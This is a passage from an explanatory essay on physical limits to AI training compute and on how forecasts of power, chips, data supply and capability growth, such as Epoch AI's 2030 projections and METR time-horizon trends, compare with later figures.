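| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Limit of present chip technology | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 200 times |
| Landauer's bound, 48,000 switches per operation | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 5,000 times |
| Landauer's bound, 480 switches per operation | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |

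Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take more than 20 years. That gain would cut the power needed for the run of 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP to about 10 GW, less than Anthropic plans to have in 2028. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chips would cost about $2 billion instead of $460 billion. Energy would therefore prevent such a run today, but with chips near this efficiency limit, delays could become the binding constraint.

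Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for only one technology. Their estimate excludes chips that compute with light or analog signals, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computers. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have to release as much heat as erasing a bit does. John von Neumann had thought that every logical operation must, as the physicist Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing information. Landauer's bound is therefore a fundamental limit on erasing a bit, but not on training a model. A practical reversible chip would still need a very different design from present ones.

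Lloyd calculated a limit that also applies to reversible computers. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. If all the energy in one kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², were used for computing, the maximum would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

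An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so Lloyd's limit is roughly 5 × 10³⁵ times higher. The comparison is loose because each of Lloyd's operations changes only a bit or two, while a 16-bit multiplication takes thousands of such changes. Real computers also cannot use most of their energy for computing, because that energy is in the mass of their particles.

Lloyd's limit is as fundamental as current physics allows, and it is the same for parallel and serial computation. Spreading a computer's energy over more logic gates makes each gate slower, and concentrating it in fewer makes each one faster, so the total number of operations per second stays the same. Fewer, faster gates suit calculations whose steps must happen in order. Training involves both parallel and serial work, because a chip can process the tokens in a batch in parallel but must compute the layers and updates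 in order.

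## How well have forecasts built on these limits done?

Forecasters turn limits into predictions by estimating how much of each input developers will have in a given year and how large a training run that amount could support. The main example is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024. More than two years later, AI's power supply is growing faster than that study projected, but many leading models use only a small part of the compute their developers have.

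### The ceilings for 2030

Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI asked whether such a run would be technically feasible and calculated a separate ceiling for power, chips, data and latency (the delays within each update):

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
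|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might control a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its portion, or about 8 GW, for a single training run.

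Epoch AI estimated how much power the 2030 run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a 27 MW cluster. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer training by three. The run would therefore need roughly 200 times the power of Meta's cluster, or about 6 GW, which is within the expected supply.

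The data ceiling is high because it includes images and video. Epoch AI calculated that text alone would support only 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP and that developers would reach that level in about five years. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens added about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI left out synthetic text because the evidence for it was mixed.

A training run has to stay within every limit, so the lowest limit determines how large it can be. Epoch AI expected power to be the lowest, followed by chips. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of its range for power at several sites is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which matches the study's conclusion.

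This way of combining the ceilings can make a forecast too optimistic. If the ranges are 80% intervals, power had about an even chance of allowing a run of that size, and chips and data each had about an 80% chance. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them would allow it would be only about a third. But they are linked, because the same investment pays for chips and power. Epoch AI also tried to keep its supply estimates conservative. Even so, the lowest of several uncertain ceilings will often be lower than the best guess for any one of them.

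Epoch AI said that developers would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but it set no upper limit on spending and left others to analyze that decision fully.

### From ceilings to trends

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, instead assumed that recent growth would continue unless there was a clear reason for it to stop. On that basis, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion.

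The report listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It relied on synthetic data, which the 2024 study had excluded. Epoch AI argued that training compute could keep growing even if human text ran out, because models generate text as they practise reasoning during reinforcement learning (RL).

Two of the report's trends are hard to reconcile. A thousandfold increase in five years means that the largest training run grows about fourfold a year, but Epoch AI expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow only 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in total. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. A run 1,000 times larger and equally long would use about 39% of the expanded capacity. Longer runs would lower that figure, but one developer would still need a far larger share of the world's chips than any has now.

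### More supply than expected, and less of it in each run

Some of the 2024 study's assumptions can already be compared with newer figures:

| | 2024 study, for 2030 | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site | 1–5 GW | just over 1 GW in November 2026 |
| US data centre capacity for AI | about 30 GW | 20–30 GW expected by late 2027 |
| World AI chips needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 100 million H100-equivalents | 16 million at the end of 2025 |
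| One developer's share of the world's AI chips | 10–40% | at most about 12% at the end of 2025 |

The power forecast looks about three years too slow. The chip requirement also looks achievable, since the world total would reach 100 million chips early in 2028 if it grew 2.3-fold a year. One developer's share is near the bottom of the assumed range. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

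The largest training runs seem close to the trend. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B would give about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. But about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

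Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including both pretraining and RL, which cast doubt on such estimates. Kaplan wrote that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

Vladimir Nesov had estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, at least 13 times as much. He started from the power a leading company could have used for one training run in late 2025, about 300 MW, enough for 200,000 H100s. He then assumed 8-bit training and the same run length and chip efficiency as in his estimate for 2024.

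Both figures could be correct because they describe different models. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest, and Nesov's estimate could apply to another company. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment thread, Nesov replied that the disclosure was consistent with more compute for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

But Nesov also lowered his estimates. He had put the Opus 4 models, a smaller Claude series, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now thinks Anthropic probably used half as many chips as he had assumed and trained with 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. These changes cut the estimate to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below Kaplan's threshold. For Fable 5.0 he used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a quarter of his earlier estimate for the year's largest models. The disclosure's wording therefore explains only part of the gap, and the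 rest was probably an overestimate.

Anthropic could have trained much larger models. At the end of 2025 it had chips equivalent to at least a million H100s. Running all of them for three months at 40% of peak speed would supply about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 30 times Kaplan's threshold. The company also had enough money for compute. Its spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You).

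A company can decide against a run because it needs the chips for customers and experiments, or for reasons unrelated to supply. In the reply, Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic voluntarily delayed until January 2027 as part of its proposals for slowing frontier development. A forecast of what chips and power make feasible cannot predict such a decision.

### Has text run out on schedule?

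Villalobos and colleagues wrongly forecast a shortage by 2024, and it is too early to judge their revised median date of 2028.

The revised forecast rested partly on the assumption that training sets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. From Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, that would give well over 100 trillion by late 2026. Published figures are much lower, such as 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-4B. The largest developers do not publish theirs, but training compute allows a rough estimate. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered his estimate of the best ratio to 60 tokens per active parameter for a mixture of experts with an eighth of its parameters active. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32 trillion tokens, and one of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 97 trillion.

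The first figure is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of text, and the second is about a third. Most Claude models of 2026 were therefore probably far from using all the available text, but the largest run in the database may have been within a few years of doing so.

The date also depends on what counts as running out. Nesov originally expected that models in 2027 would ideally be trained on 350 trillion tokens, when only about 200 trillion unique ones would be available. He assumed that developers would keep training by repeating some text and making models somewhat larger than the ideal. By 2031, they would make almost four passes over the data. His revised figures for the 2027 model, 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the lower token ratio, reduce the requirement to about 120 trillion tokens, so the shortage would begin later.

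### Forecasts of a slowdown

Nesov, who expects rising costs to slow the growth of training compute after 2028, has also projected it year by year:

| Year of model | Power for the run | Pretraining compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

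In Nesov's table, compute grows almost fourfold a year until 2029 and about 1.7-fold a year after that. Developers reach Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, only about a year after the date in the 2024 study. But Nesov made the table before Anthropic's disclosure, and has since cut his figure for 2027 to a quarter of the original. If the figures for every other year were cut by the same proportion and growth continued at 1.7-fold a year, developers would reach that level around 2034.

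*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how much better methods stretch each operation:

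Y = F(A · C)

The second makes progress in methods depend on E, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the result is

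growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of (C + E)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon, and the doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

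Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they had to complete such tasks 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

The experimental support is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods stayed about the same while compute varied. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, as their model requires, but showed signs of levelling off in the largest models.

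Their central assumption is that experimental compute limits progress in methods. In another version they tested, where the number of human researchers matters, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%, almost as much as in the central version. Neither version allows for AI systems doing so much research that methods improve quickly even without more chips.

### Can better methods make up for slower growth in compute?

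The time horizon has grown faster than this model predicted. On 20 November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. A seven-month doubling time would have put them at about seven hours. At the new pace, models would reach a month of work (about 170 hours) before the end of 2027.

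Growth in compute explains only part of this speed-up. A seven-month doubling time means growing 3.3-fold a year, while a 3.6-month doubling time means growing tenfold. Under the proportional rule, growth in research and training compute would also have had to rise from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. But OpenAI's total computing power was roughly quadrupling a year, and Anthropic's compute spending was growing at a similar rate.

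The earlier trend was also not quite as steady as the model assumes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, around when developers began putting more effort into RL. The change in METR's tasks makes the latest figures harder to compare with the old trend but is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Methods have improved quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models across many tests and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold. If growth in training compute then falls to 1.4-fold a year but methods keep improving at the same pace, effective compute still grows 8.4-fold a year, and its growth rate on a logarithmic scale falls by only a third.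 If progress in methods instead slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the growth rate falls by three quarters.

The effect of a slowdown therefore depends mostly on what drives progress in methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that research at the company has sped up over the past year and attributes 80% of the increase to AI. METR had access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

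Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounted for less than half of that acceleration. AI agents give researchers more ideas to test, which gives the company a reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and compute stays fixed, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast, and if research compute doubles too, it becomes twice as fast. On this view, AI labour can offset part of a compute slowdown but not all of it.

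Kaplan's disclosure fits this intermediate view. It shows that better methods can advance the frontier without record-breaking training runs, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that keeps its final runs small may use the saved compute for experiments to find those better methods.

### Recurring errors

Forecasters most often err by assuming that developers will use all the resources available to them. This makes forecasts of run size too high and predicted shortages too early. Better information about how companies divide their compute would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing it regularly. Until other companies publish it too, an estimate based on a company's chips or power is closer to an upper bound than to a prediction.

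Forecasters also tend to assume that methods will stay fixed, which can make them too optimistic or too pessimistic. Forecasts based on Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule would have made text look plentiful. Those based on Hoffmann and colleagues' rule overstate the shortage if they ignore synthetic data and repeated passes over the same text. Forecasting ability from training compute alone would have missed most of what reinforcement learning added.

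A third error is to assume that the next limit will stop growth. Between 2023 and late 2026, the industry's concern shifted from chip packaging to capital, but compute kept growing. The forecasts of a slowdown after 2028 could fail in the same way if AI revenue grows fast enough to pay for the next expansion. The slowdown could also come earlier, because the forecasts depend on lenders continuing to finance growth until 2028.
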